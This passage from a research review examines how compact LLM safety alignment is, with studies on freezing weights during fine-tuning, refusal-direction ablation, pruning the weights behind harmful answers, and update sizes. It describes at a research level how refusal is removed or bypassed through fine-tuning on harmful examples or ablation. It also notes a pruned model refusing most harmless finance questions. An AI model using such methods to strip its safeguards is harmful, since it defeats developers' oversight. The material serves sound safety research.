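| Model and training data | Before | Fine-tuned, nothing frozen | Some shared units frozen | All shared units frozen |
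|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B chat, first dataset | 0.3 | 16.1 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama-2 7B chat, second dataset | 0.3 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct, first dataset | 3.0 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct, second dataset | 3.0 | 37.2 | 28.2 | 23.6 |

"Preserves" overstates some of these results. With all shared units frozen, the method prevented about three-quarters of the increase in the best case and about a fifth in the worst. For Llama-3, the researchers also froze the first 12 layers to save computing power, so the protection in that model isn't due to the selected units alone. The fine-tuned models kept their scores on ordinary tasks, so the freezing didn't simply stop them from learning.

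The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, mainly because Li and Kim's fine-tuning did much less damage to begin with. Both studies fine-tuned Llama-2 on the same kind of ordinary data, then used phrase matching to score its answers to harmful requests from the same collection. Attacks succeeded up to 94% of the time in Wei and colleagues' tests and 5.3% of the time in Li and Kim's. In the mildest condition Wei and colleagues tested, freezing helped too.

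*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), provides more direct evidence that the amount of harmful training matters. They froze all the layers up to the depth where they could restore refusal, which in Llama-3.1 8B meant the first 18 of its 32 layers, and then trained the rest on harmful examples. The model still refused after ten examples, but its refusals had collapsed by 25. After 100, refusal was close to zero in all six models they tested, which came from four families. The location of the frozen layers also mattered when there were few harmful examples, since freezing the same number of layers elsewhere helped less.

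The results also depend on how answers are scored. Lee and colleagues counted explicit refusals separately from answers that a safety classifier judged unsafe. In the models with frozen layers, explicit refusals almost disappeared, but the share of answers that were judged safe without containing a refusal rose from 7% to 30%. Two-thirds of those answers contained a legal or ethical warning. Scoring by refusal phrases would show a complete failure here, while scoring by a harmfulness judge would show partial protection. Wei and colleagues used refusal phrases, and Li and Kim's main results come from judges.

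Third, the methods freeze different kinds of component. Freezing a neuron fixes all the weights it uses, whereas freezing scattered weights leaves most neurons partly free to change. This could favour Li and Kim's method, but measuring how much would require testing both methods under the same training.

Neither study shows that a small region accounts for the loss of safety. Li and Kim got their best results only by also freezing the shared units, which make up about 70% of Llama-2's units. Wei and colleagues had to freeze a similar share of the weights to get much benefit. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes freezing methods as effective but limiting what a model can learn, while Ponkshe and colleagues cite earlier studies in which freezing was not enough. Both descriptions can be fair, depending on the amount of training.

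### How training gets around frozen weights

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. A simpler explanation is also possible. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) points out that a frozen neuron can still receive different inputs, because other weights keep changing the running list of activations it reads. In the voting machine, an experimenter could leave the gate untouched but rewire the voters or cut the gate's output cable, and the machine would comply even though the gate still worked.

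Lee and colleagues partly observed this by copying the original model's activations at one layer, for every token, into the model that had undergone harmful fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1 8B, copying them at layer 15 restored many refusals, so the layers above could still turn the right activations into a refusal even though they had also been fine-tuned. When the researchers froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the training, they had to copy activations at layer 27 or 28 to get the same effect. Training had broken refusal at a later point because it could no longer change the earlier layers.

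This fits the idea that refusal depends on a series of necessary steps, since protecting one step still lets fine-tuning disrupt the others. Freezing experiments therefore can't refute the claim that a set of weights is necessary for refusal, but they do refute the inference that fine-tuning succeeds because it damages that set.

Guo and colleagues place the damage from fine-tuning on ordinary examples mostly in the last layers. At each layer, they measured which words the activations favoured at the start of an answer. In the fine-tuned model, support for refusal words still grew through the network, but support for compliant words grew earlier and ended higher. This suggests that fine-tuning outweighed the refusal signal rather than erasing it. Copying the final layer's activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusal.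 This is weaker evidence than it appears, because those activations determine the next word almost directly, so copying them was bound to transfer nearly everything.

The ability to recognize harmful prompts can survive harmful fine-tuning, but it may not come from alignment. In Lee and colleagues' models, a classifier trained before the harmful fine-tuning could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones afterwards. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored from 0.75 to 0.995 after fine-tuning on 100 examples. But three of the base models, which had no safety training, separated the same prompts almost as well as the aligned models, scoring 0.91 to 0.94 compared with 0.95 to 0.98. A classifier that only counted words scored about 0.84. The surviving signal is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning preserves the base model's knowledge, but poor evidence that any safety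 training remains.

### The elasticity account

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that alignment is fragile because models generally tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity and attribute it to the much larger amount of data used in pretraining. Their explanation does not involve critical weights. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) lists their explanation as an alternative to the view that alignment training is inherently brittle.

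Ji and colleagues start from the equivalence between prediction and compression. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token that the model predicted with probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. A model that predicts a text better can therefore store it in fewer bits. On this view, a language model is a compressor with limited capacity, and it compresses the pretraining text, the alignment data and any data added later together. To keep the total compressed length short, it should favour the largest dataset.

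If a pretraining set has a million documents and an alignment set has a thousand, adding 100 documents increases the first by 0.01% and the second by 10%, a thousandfold difference. Ji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, compression of the smaller set changes faster than compression of the larger set, by roughly the ratio of their sizes. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much more than the stiff one.

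The proof treats text as branching sequences of zeros and ones, and assumes that a model of a given size captures them perfectly down to a certain depth and not beyond. It also assumes a particular mathematical form for how often different sequences occur, which the researchers call the theory's main limitation.

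## Evidence from comparing models before and after alignment training

On the elasticity account, alignment training only weakly changes a model that pretraining has already shaped. Researchers can examine this more directly by comparing a base model with its aligned version to see what alignment training created and what was already there. The comparison also avoids the problem of Gregory's radio, because a base model is an undamaged, working system.

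### Harm and refusal in base models

After identifying the refusal direction in 13 chat models, researchers looked for it in four base models. They gave each base model harmful and harmless instructions and measured how similar its activations were to the refusal direction of the matching chat model. The similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They concluded that safety training had repurposed a representation the base models already had.

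A base model could separate the instructions along this direction by topic alone, without using the direction to refuse. Testing whether it does requires changing the direction in a base model and counting refusals, as *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) did. Base models don't refuse reliably, but they often do when the prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant. Given 100 harmful requests in roughly that format, three base models refused 48% on average, and their chat versions refused 90%.

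In two of the base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, erasing the refusal direction ended nearly all refusals. Adding it made them refuse over 88% of the harmful requests, whether the direction came from the base model or the chat model. So the direction already controlled refusal in these two models, and safety training seems to have strengthened that existing mechanism.

Contaminated data could explain this. Developers trained both models after ChatGPT's release, so the pretraining text may contain many of its refusals. Commenters on the post added that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of the pretraining data, and that the developers of Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, had mixed in instruction data and text from earlier Qwen models. A "base model" of this kind may, in effect, already have had some alignment training.

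LLaMA 1 7B is a cleaner case because its training data predates ChatGPT. It also refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and many claimed that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Erasing the refusal direction didn't stop them. Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public collection of text, refused only 13%. It refused every harmful request when a system prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, though often by claiming the same kind of incompetence. One guess in the discussion was that people online often write that they can't help because they don't know how. The base models without contaminated data therefore had some tendency to refuse, but probably not through the mechanism that chat models use.

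### Directions that transfer one way

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that post-training changes the refusal direction. They computed separate directions for the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, an instruction-tuned version and the final chat model. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity to the other two and little effect on the chat model.

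| Direction applied to the chat model | Harmful requests refused after erasing it (%) | Harmless requests refused after adding it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 0 |
| The chat model's own | 1 | 100 |
| The instruction-tuned model's | 36 | 98 |
| The base model's | 95 | 8 |

Other parts of the model changed much less. A direction that separates true statements from false ones was very similar before and after post-training. On the chat model, a classifier built from the base model's direction performed within four percentage points of one built from the chat model's own direction. The model also stored facts in almost the same places. Refusal therefore seems to be among the things post-training changes most.

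This is compatible with the finding that base models already express the chat model's refusal direction. Suppose that direction is (1, 0), and that in the base model the average for harmful prompts lies (2, 10) away from the average for harmless ones. Harmful prompts then score 2 points higher on average along the chat model's direction, so the base model expresses it. But the base model's own direction, (2, 10), has a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with (1, 0). The base model separates the prompts along many directions, and safety training could have selected one along which the separation is small.

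The base model's direction may also be a poor estimate. Erasing it in the base model lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%, so its failure in another model is weak evidence. Still, the direction has some effect, since adding it to the instruction-tuned version made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests.

### Neurons that were already there

*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined neurons instead of directions. The researchers trained Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to follow instructions and then gave them safety training. They chose the neurons whose activations changed most during safety training as candidate safety neurons. While a model without safety training wrote an answer, they copied the candidates' activations into it from the safety-trained version, token by token.

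Copying about 20,000 neurons, 3% to 6% of the total, gave the instruction-tuned models over 90% of the safety-trained models' safety score. Copying random neurons had no effect. The base models also closed roughly two-thirds of the safety gap to the safety-trained versions on the main test. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety neurons are "prevalent in the pre-trained base models".

Their design made that conclusion hard to avoid. The training method could only turn the activity of existing neurons up or down, so it could not change what a neuron detects. The copied activations also came from a safety-trained model reading the same text, so the base models were given its decisions rather than having to compute them. The experiment does show that the later parts of a base model can turn such signals into a safe answer.

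The neurons don't look like a dedicated safety module. The highest-scoring ones promoted words for food, conjunctions or closing brackets, none of which relate to safety. Many also mattered for helpfulness. When the researchers set about 15,000 shared neurons to the values they had in a model trained for helpfulness, the safe model became more helpful and less safe. Five training runs with different random seeds produced sets of neurons that overlapped by more than 95%. These sets were far more stable than the regions Li and colleagues compared across ten datasets, but the five runs all used the same data. Kazemi and colleagues similarly report that neurons tied to refusal in four chat models already responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts in the base versions, and that alignment mainly changed when they respond.

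These findings suggest that refusal builds at least partly on abilities the base model already has. A base model can tell many harmful requests from harmless ones, can continue a refusal, and sometimes refuses harmful requests. Safety training has to make it do so reliably. In Llama-3.1 8B, it raised the refusal rate on harmful requests from 21% to 98%. A fairly small change might be enough for that, so the evidence fits training that links an existing judgement of harm to refusal at least as well as it fits compact encoding. But most of the evidence concerns refusal, and alignment training could also have changed how a model produces the answers it is supposed to withhold.

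### Weights that support harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues studied those answers. They scored each weight on harmful answers instead of refusals, and kept the sign that Wei and colleagues had thrown away:

signed score = w × slope

A weight's signed score is its value times the slope of the loss, and setting the weight to zero changes the loss by about minus this score. Suppose a weight of 0.5 has a slope of −0.08 on a harmful answer. Its signed score is −0.04, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.04 and makes the answer less probable, which means the weight was making the answer more probable. With a slope of 0.08, the score would be +0.04, and the weight would have been making the answer less probable. Orgad and colleagues pruned only weights with strongly negative scores, and spared any that had a large unsigned score on ordinary instructions.

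They did this in Llama-3.1 8B and in the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights. Refusals hide what a model could have written, so they tested the pruned models with refusal bypassed in several ways. In the hardest condition, Llama's harmfulness score fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned 14B Qwen model scored 0.13 and the 32B model scored 0.46, so much of the ability survived in the larger one.

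Pruning also partly protected the models against fine-tuning on ordinary data. After such training, the intact Llama scored 0.30 for harmfulness and the pruned one 0.04. The benefit was much smaller in the larger Qwen model, where pruning lowered the score from 0.22 to 0.15.

Two controls suggest that the choice of weights matters. Removing the same number of random weights, of similar size and from the same parts of the network, changed neither harmfulness nor ordinary abilities. Removing the next weights on the list reduced harmfulness, but by less than removing the first ones did.

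In another control, Orgad and colleagues applied the method to factual knowledge, using 1,000 trivia questions. As they pruned more of the weights behind correct answers, the models also lost the ability to give harmful answers, roughly in proportion. So the method can't remove every ability without damaging others. The researchers do not conclude that harmfulness is uniquely separable. The control may also be a little unfair, because harmful answers rely on factual knowledge, while trivia answers don't rely on anything harmful, and removing an ability that others rely on will damage them too. A better comparison would be another specialised kind of writing.

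### One mechanism for many kinds of harm

The earlier pruning studies left open whether weights selected with one kind of request matter for another. Orgad and colleagues tested this for harmful answers, though not for refusals. They pruned weights selected using one kind of harm, such as malware, and tested the model on another, such as hate speech. They left out requests that belonged to both kinds, such as one for malware that steals personal data. For almost every pair, pruning with one kind substantially reduced harmful answers of the other.

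The weights selected for different kinds of harm also overlapped substantially with each other, but hardly at all with the weights for trivia questions. The near-zero overlap with trivia is unsurprising, because two random sets that each contain 0.001% of a model's weights would have an expected overlap of about 0.000005. The overlap between kinds of harm is the informative result, since chance can't explain it.

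However, these weights seem to be involved in answering whenever a topic is close to something the model has learned to refuse, even when the question is harmless. The researchers also asked the pruned models harmless questions about personal finance, a field in which models learn to refuse some requests. Llama refused 2% of them before pruning and 70% afterwards. The Qwen models still answered most of them but now often apologised first.

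### How separability changes with training

Orgad and colleagues compared the separability of base and aligned models, measured by how far pruning could reduce harmful answers for a given loss of accuracy on trivia questions. With a permitted loss of 0.05, pruning could cut harmfulness by 47.5% in the base version of Llama-3.1 8B and by 92.2% in the aligned version.

The difference was small in Qwen2.5, with figures of 93.5% and 96.3% for the 14-billion-weight model and 93.4% and 94.0% for the larger one. Orgad and colleagues point out that the Qwen base models already refuse, which suggests their pretraining included some alignment data. The commenters' remarks about Qwen2 support this. But existing refusals can't fully explain the small difference, because a version of OLMo-3 7B from partway through pretraining refused or gave warnings about as often as the Qwen base models, yet pruning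 reduced its harmfulness by only 46.4%.

Part of the reduction in harmfulness also comes from refusal. Refusals tended to rise most where pruning reduced harmfulness most, with a correlation of 0.66. The researchers therefore repeated the test on post-trained models after ablating refusal. OLMo-3 is especially useful here because its developers released a copy from each stage of training. The results in the table are limited to a loss of at most 0.10 in trivia accuracy.

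| Stage of OLMo-3 7B | Cut in harmfulness, refusal intact (%) | Cut in harmfulness, refusal ablated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1 | Not tested |
| Middle of pretraining's later stages | 54.7 | Not tested |
| Training on long texts | 77.6 | Not tested |
| Instruction tuning | 82.4 | 38.5 |
| Preference tuning | 98.0 | 94.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1 | 95.6 |

After instruction tuning, harmful answers in OLMo-3 looked fairly separable, but more than half of the effect disappeared once the model couldn't refuse. After preference tuning, nearly all of the effect remained. Mistral 7B Instruct, which had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training, resembled the instruction-tuned OLMo-3, with the effect falling from 90.4% to 39.7% once it couldn't refuse.

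Allowing a loss of 0.10 is generous for a model whose trivia accuracy was only about 0.44. With a limit of 0.05, the cut after ablating refusal was still much larger for preference tuning (83.1%) and reinforcement learning (72.8%) than for instruction tuning (38.5%). But the harmful requests in this comparison came from the same collection as those used to compute the scores, and Llama's fall from 0.67 to 0.35 on new requests suggests that the cuts would be smaller on requests from other sources.

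Orgad and colleagues call the change "mechanistic compression". A base model presumably uses much the same weights to write a guide to committing fraud as to write any other guide. Preference tuning penalises only the fraud guide, which could lead the model to use more distinct weights for it. But the researchers don't know whether preference tuning itself is responsible or whether longer training of another kind would do the same. Separability also varied with size among aligned Qwen2.5 models. Harmful answers were not separable at 1.5 billion weights, were separable with considerable side effects at 7 billion, and were most separable at 14 and 32 billion.

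If this is right, it contradicts the strict thin-layer reading, since training changed more of the model than its refusal mechanism. Preference tuning made harmful answers much easier for researchers to remove, but the model was still as able to write them as before. With refusal ablated and nothing else pruned, OLMo-3 scored 0.60 for harmfulness after instruction tuning, 0.64 after preference tuning and 0.62 after reinforcement learning.

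### Producing harm, refusing it and recognising it

Removing the weights behind harmful answers left the models able to refuse, and removing the weights behind refusal left them able to give harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues describe this as a double dissociation. The usual argument that a double dissociation rules out a single underlying quantity doesn't apply directly, because it assumes that both abilities improve as the quantity rises. Refusing and answering are opposites, so a single scale of willingness to comply could produce the same pattern if one ablation lowered it and the other raised it. That scale can't explain the incoherent text that the models often wrote when both sets of weights were removed and they could apparently neither comply nor refuse.

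The researchers also asked models whether a request was harmful and why. The table gives the results for two models, with the smaller of their two refusal ablations.

| Model and weights removed | Harmful requests called harmful (%) | Harmless requests called harmful (%) | Explanation score (1–5) | Trivia accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, none | 99 | 2 | 4.6 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, harmful answers | 100 | 32 | 4.2 | 64 |
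| Llama-3.1 8B, refusal | 99 | 39 | 3.0 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, none | 99 | 0 | 5.0 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, harmful answers | 90 | 8 | 3.9 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, refusal | 63 | 0 | 3.7 | 69 |

Models that had lost much of their ability to produce harm could still recognise and explain it, although Llama became oversensitive and called almost a third of harmless requests harmful. These abilities were visible only after the researchers bypassed refusal. Without this bypass, the pruned Qwen model declined to classify 91% of the requests and to explain 99% of them. Orgad and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal is a gate in front of other abilities, and write that safety training builds the gate "without modifying the underlying capabilities".

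The location of the weights supports the view that refusal works like a gate. Removing refusal weights from five to seven adjacent layers had as much effect as removing them everywhere. The weights behind harmful answers are very few, but they are spread through much of the network. In Llama, the researchers had to remove them from half of the layers to match the effect of removing them everywhere, and in the Qwen models even half wasn't enough.

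The refusal results fit this picture less well. Removing the refusal weights damaged the recognition of harm in both models, while trivia accuracy hardly changed. A pure gate should leave recognition intact, and this result is close to what compact encoding predicts. The older refusal ablation, which removes far more weights, did more damage. After it, Qwen classified only 18% of harmful requests as harmful. When it classified a request to pirate software as harmful, the reason it gave was that the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous.

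The lower explanation scores after the smaller ablation may not mean that the models stopped understanding harm, because they tended to carry out a harmful request when asked to explain what was wrong with it. The classification errors could also come from a shifted threshold for calling a request harmful. Llama called too many requests harmful and Qwen too few, but both still treated harmful and harmless requests very differently. Qwen's results after the older ablation are harder to explain this way, because it called harmless requests harmful almost as often as harmful ones (12% versus 18%).

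Orgad and colleagues also tried to directly remove the models' ability to recognize harm. In Llama, they couldn't do this without ruining the model's trivia answers and its ability to write coherently, so recognizing harm seems to depend on much of what Llama uses for language in general. After pruning, Qwen no longer called any request harmful, but it answered "no" to everything and its explanations still scored 4.5 out of 5. The pruning may have removed little more than its tendency to say "yes".

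The sets of weights for these abilities barely overlapped (below 0.033), even though removing one set often affected another ability. This fits the researchers' claim that each set is necessary but not sufficient for its ability, since much of what an ability depends on seems to lie outside its set.

Further training gives the same impression. After fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples, the pruned models recovered much of their ability to give harmful answers, far more than so few examples could have taught them from scratch. But a separate model scored their answers as less useful to someone with bad intentions than those of unpruned models given the same training. Some of the pruned models' answers had the headings and numbered steps of a harmful answer but very little usable content.

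## How compact other trained abilities are

The small size of safety-critical parts is informative about safety only if other abilities are less compact. Orgad and colleagues tried to make this comparison with a trivia control, but most of the other evidence comes from studies of how training changes a model, many of them about mathematics. These studies mainly measure the size of the update that adds an ability, whereas pruning studies measure the size of the critical region, the part researchers have to remove to disable an ability.

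### Thirteen trained numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 chat model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers (26 bytes). They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training favours the attempts that end in the right answer. When they trained 13 numbers on written solutions instead, the model reached only 83%.

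The method changes each weight matrix W as follows:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest components of W, and each P is a small, fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the multipliers v, which many weight matrices share, so each of the 13 numbers affects weights in many parts of the network. The update can therefore change most of the model's weights.

Morris and colleagues think reinforcement learning does better here because it gives the model less information to learn. If the model attempts a problem four times and each attempt is marked right or wrong, the results carry at most four bits of information. A written solution contains far more, including wording that has nothing to do with reaching the answer, and supervised training makes the model learn all of it.

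The model could already solve most of the problems before this training. Another experiment in the same paper used a score of 88.2% for the original model, taken from another group's tests, and training 13 numbers raised it to 91.8%. Some of the 15-point gain may therefore depend on how the researchers tested the original model. Training 13 numbers also raised the average score on six mathematics tests, most of them harder, from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%, so the 13 numbers achieved about two-thirds of the gain from full training.

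Llama models responded less, reaching 85% on the school problems with about 500 trained numbers and barely improving with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. A 26-byte update that improves a model's mathematics doesn't show that its mathematics fits into 26 bytes, and a small update that makes a model refuse is no better evidence of how much of the model refusal uses.

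### The shortest program for a task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues offer a way to separate what an update adds from what the model already supplies. They define the complexity of a task at a given score as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

C(task, score) = min {length of P : P reaches the score}

C(task, score | model) is the same quantity when the program can also use the model's weights. The difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task.

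Suppose someone wants to solve 70% of a set of mathematics problems and has found three programs that use the same base model.

| What the program adds to the model | Length in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt with a few worked examples | 3,000 | 60% |
| Compressed training examples | 40,000 | 75% |
| The numbers for a weight update | 10,000,000 | 80% |

The complexity of reaching 70% with the model is at most 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. It could be lower, since a shorter program may exist. For 78%, the best available upper bound is 10 million bits. If the shortest program that reaches 70% without the model takes 8 billion bits, then the model supplies at least 7,999,960,000 of them.

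In the experiments, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of school mathematics problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, just over half a kilobyte, raised the largest model, OLMo-3 32B, to 72.2%. Raising it about six more points, to 78.4%, took about 151 kilobytes.

Post-training then greatly shortened the program needed for good performance. To get the best scores they could from the 7-billion-weight OLMo-3 base model, Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed programs of about 600 kilobytes for mathematics and 3 megabytes for following instructions. With the post-trained model, lengthening the program beyond about a kilobyte made little difference to the scores. One reason may be that the post-training data included training examples for both tests.

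The most striking figure is 6.2 gigabytes, for mathematics with the 3-billion-weight SmolLM3 base model. Storing every weight in the model takes roughly that much space, so the program behind the figure was probably a complete retrained copy. A program of a few megabytes that contained the compressed training data and repeated the training should, in principle, do about as well, so the figure is a very loose upper bound.

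Task complexity makes precise the earlier comparison with a three-line program that calls a million-line library. The program is short if the library is available and very long if it has to include the library's code. A keyword filter, by contrast, needs no model, and a list of a thousand words takes up only a few kilobytes. Refusing blatantly harmful requests might therefore have low complexity with or without a model. The list would fail on disguised requests, and a program that handled them without a model would presumably have to be enormous. If a short program could handle them well with a base model's help, most of the judgement of harm would have to come from the model.

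Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not run this test on refusal, and they acknowledge that complexity without a model is difficult to estimate. Even a clear result would describe the shortest possible program, and safety training may produce something that works quite differently. For example, a model could refuse based on keywords even if a few hundred bytes would have been enough to connect refusal to its knowledge of harm.

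The measure also leaves out robustness. A score is an average over a fixed distribution of requests, so a program can score well even if an attacker can easily find a wording that defeats it. The length of the program that installs refusal also doesn't show how hard refusal is to undo. That would require measuring the shortest program that gets harmful answers out of the aligned model. Since fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can cause widespread failures, that program may be very short too. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose using their measure to estimate how much easier an unsafe task becomes when a model's weights are released.

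### Counting changed weights

Researchers can also compare a model's weights before and after training to count how many changed. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this for released models in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They found that reinforcement learning changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94%. They count preference tuning as reinforcement learning, so their results cover a stage that often includes safety training.

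In two cases, the training was repeated with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. The resulting models performed as well as the fully trained ones or slightly better, and over 90% of their weights matched. The changed weights were spread across nearly all the matrices in the network, so they did not form a compact module.

The updates were also nearly full rank, at more than 99% of the maximum. A full-rank update can still change few weights. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an update to the diagonal alone changes 4,096 weights, or 0.02% of the total, and has full rank. A rank-1 update can change every weight, so whether an update counts as small depends on whether it is measured by rank or by the number of weights changed.

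The number of changed weights depended heavily on how familiar the training data were to the model. When researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on its own correct answers, 91% of its weights stayed the same, compared with only about 7% in models whose preference tuning used unfamiliar data. A sparse update may therefore show that the model was already close to the desired behaviour, whatever that behaviour was.

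Rounding also accounts for part of the sparsity. Developers often store weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, which has no value between 1 and about 1.008. If training raises a weight from 1 to 1.003, the stored weight is still 1. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted with a test suited to bf16 and found that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged. When they increased the learning rate, which makes each training step larger, most of the sparsity disappeared. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) similarly describes updates that change nearly every weight at full precision but leave about 99% of the stored weights the same.

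But different training runs tend to change the same weights, which rounding can't explain. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and methods. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 0.58 on average, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. The pretrained model seems to influence where visible changes occur, even when the training content differs.

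Rank has its own measurement problem, because a count of directions treats weak and strong ones alike. Suppose an update has one direction of strength 10 and 99 directions of strength 1. If every direction with at least 1% of the top strength counts, the rank is 100. Another measure, stable rank, divides the sum of the squared strengths by the largest square:

(10² + 99 × 1²) / 10² = 1.99

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured the update from instruction tuning a small Qwen model. The count of directions was 97% of the maximum, close to the 99.6% for random noise, but the stable rank was 4.5 times lower than for noise. The update therefore had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

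Altaf then checked whether this shape was related to alignment. Training the same model on Wikipedia articles or computer code produced almost the same stable rank as instruction tuning. As a control for preference tuning, Altaf swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the examples, which left no consistent preference to learn. The model trained on real preferences chose the preferred answer in 65% of new cases, while the control model did so in 51%, about chance. Their updates still had nearly identical shapes. The most concentrated update came from training on Wikipedia text with its words scrambled. A concentrated update is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything as specific as safety.

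### Small updates that install safety

Small updates can also train a model to be safe. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a number of parameters equal to about 0.2% of the model's total. Their method, SAILS, uses sparse autoencoders to find features that differ between safe and unsafe answers, then starts the update in the corresponding directions.

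On Gemma 2 9B, SAILS raised the share of safe answers from 57.6% to 99.6%. An ordinary low-rank update of the same size reached 92.4%, and training every weight reached 92.2%. The developer's chat model, which had far more post-training, scored 98.2%. The starting directions seem to have mattered more than the number of trained parameters, at least with this training data.

In a 9-billion-parameter model, 0.19% is about 17 million parameters, over a million times as many as Morris and colleagues trained for mathematics. The gap doesn't show that safety needs more parameters, because SAILS began with a base model and written examples, whereas the mathematics experiment began with a chat model and used reinforcement learning, which works much better than training on examples when updates are tiny. The SAILS researchers also weren't looking for the smallest update that would work. Still, these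 figures don't support the idea that safety is unusually compact.

Qi's work on safety-critical parameters is especially useful because it measures an update and a critical region with the same scoring method. Wei and colleagues had multiplied the slope for each weight by the weight's value. Qi's method instead multiplies the slope by a standard deviation, to estimate how far the weight is likely to move. Its slope also measures change in a judge model's safety rating of the model's answers, rather than in the probability of a written refusal.

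The researchers used these scores to choose 1% of the weights in the base and chat versions of Llama-3 8B. They trained the chosen weights in the base model on safety data and added random noise to those in the chat model. The table shows attack success rates on the same test.

| Weights changed | Base model after safety training (%) | Chat model after added noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 15.3 |
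| 1% with the highest scores | 5.2 | 59.1 |
| 1% at random | 32.7 | 15.6 |

The first column of results concerns the size of an update, and the second concerns the size of a critical region. Both effects are strong at 1%, but one can occur without the other. Adding noise to 0.1% of the chat model's weights raised attack success to 42.4%; we can't infer from this how many weights its developers had to change to make it safe.

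Safety training was also possible in less sensitive weights. When the researchers trained a random 5% of the base model's weights, attack success fell to somewhat above 20%, which was still much higher than with the chosen 1%.

The choice of which weights to train mattered even less for mathematics. The researchers taught the chat model school mathematics by training only the 10% of weights with the lowest safety scores, and its accuracy rose from 71.1% to 78.0%. Training a random 10% instead raised it to 77.8%. So a model can learn the same skill about equally well through different sets of weights, and the location of an update depends partly on which weights researchers allow to change.

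### Critical regions for skills and facts

The fairest comparison with the pruning studies would measure the critical regions for other abilities in the same way. Mukherjee and colleagues cite related work by Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), who located skills in fine-tuned models, and Bayazit and colleagues (2024), who looked for subnetworks in pretrained models that were critical to particular knowledge. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, such studies found sparse subnetworks crucial for encoding specific knowledge.

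The model learned that knowledge in pretraining, so a small critical region is not by itself a sign that post-training added a thin layer. This challenges the inference from smallness more directly than the studies of updates do, because it also concerns the size of a critical region. But a set of facts is much narrower than a tendency to refuse thousands of different requests, so finding a small region for a few facts would be less surprising. It also doesn't establish that broad abilities such as mathematics have equally small regions.

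### Is all post-training superficial?

Training a model in mathematics or instruction following can also take only very small updates, so the small size of a safety update isn't a good reason to single out safety as superficial. But all post-training might be superficial, as Jain and colleagues' account of wrappers suggests.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues report that Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) consider the superficial alignment hypothesis incomplete because performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more post-training. If a base model already had the ability and needed only the right format, a few examples should be enough.

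Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the target score. A short program may reach a high score even if the last few points require much more information. This preserves a modest version of the hypothesis, in which much of a model's performance takes little information to unlock, but it doesn't refute the critics' main point. The best program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found for the SmolLM3 base model solved 58.4% of the mathematics problems, while the post-trained model could reach 82.8%. Either their search missed much better programs or post-training taught the model something that their training examples did not.

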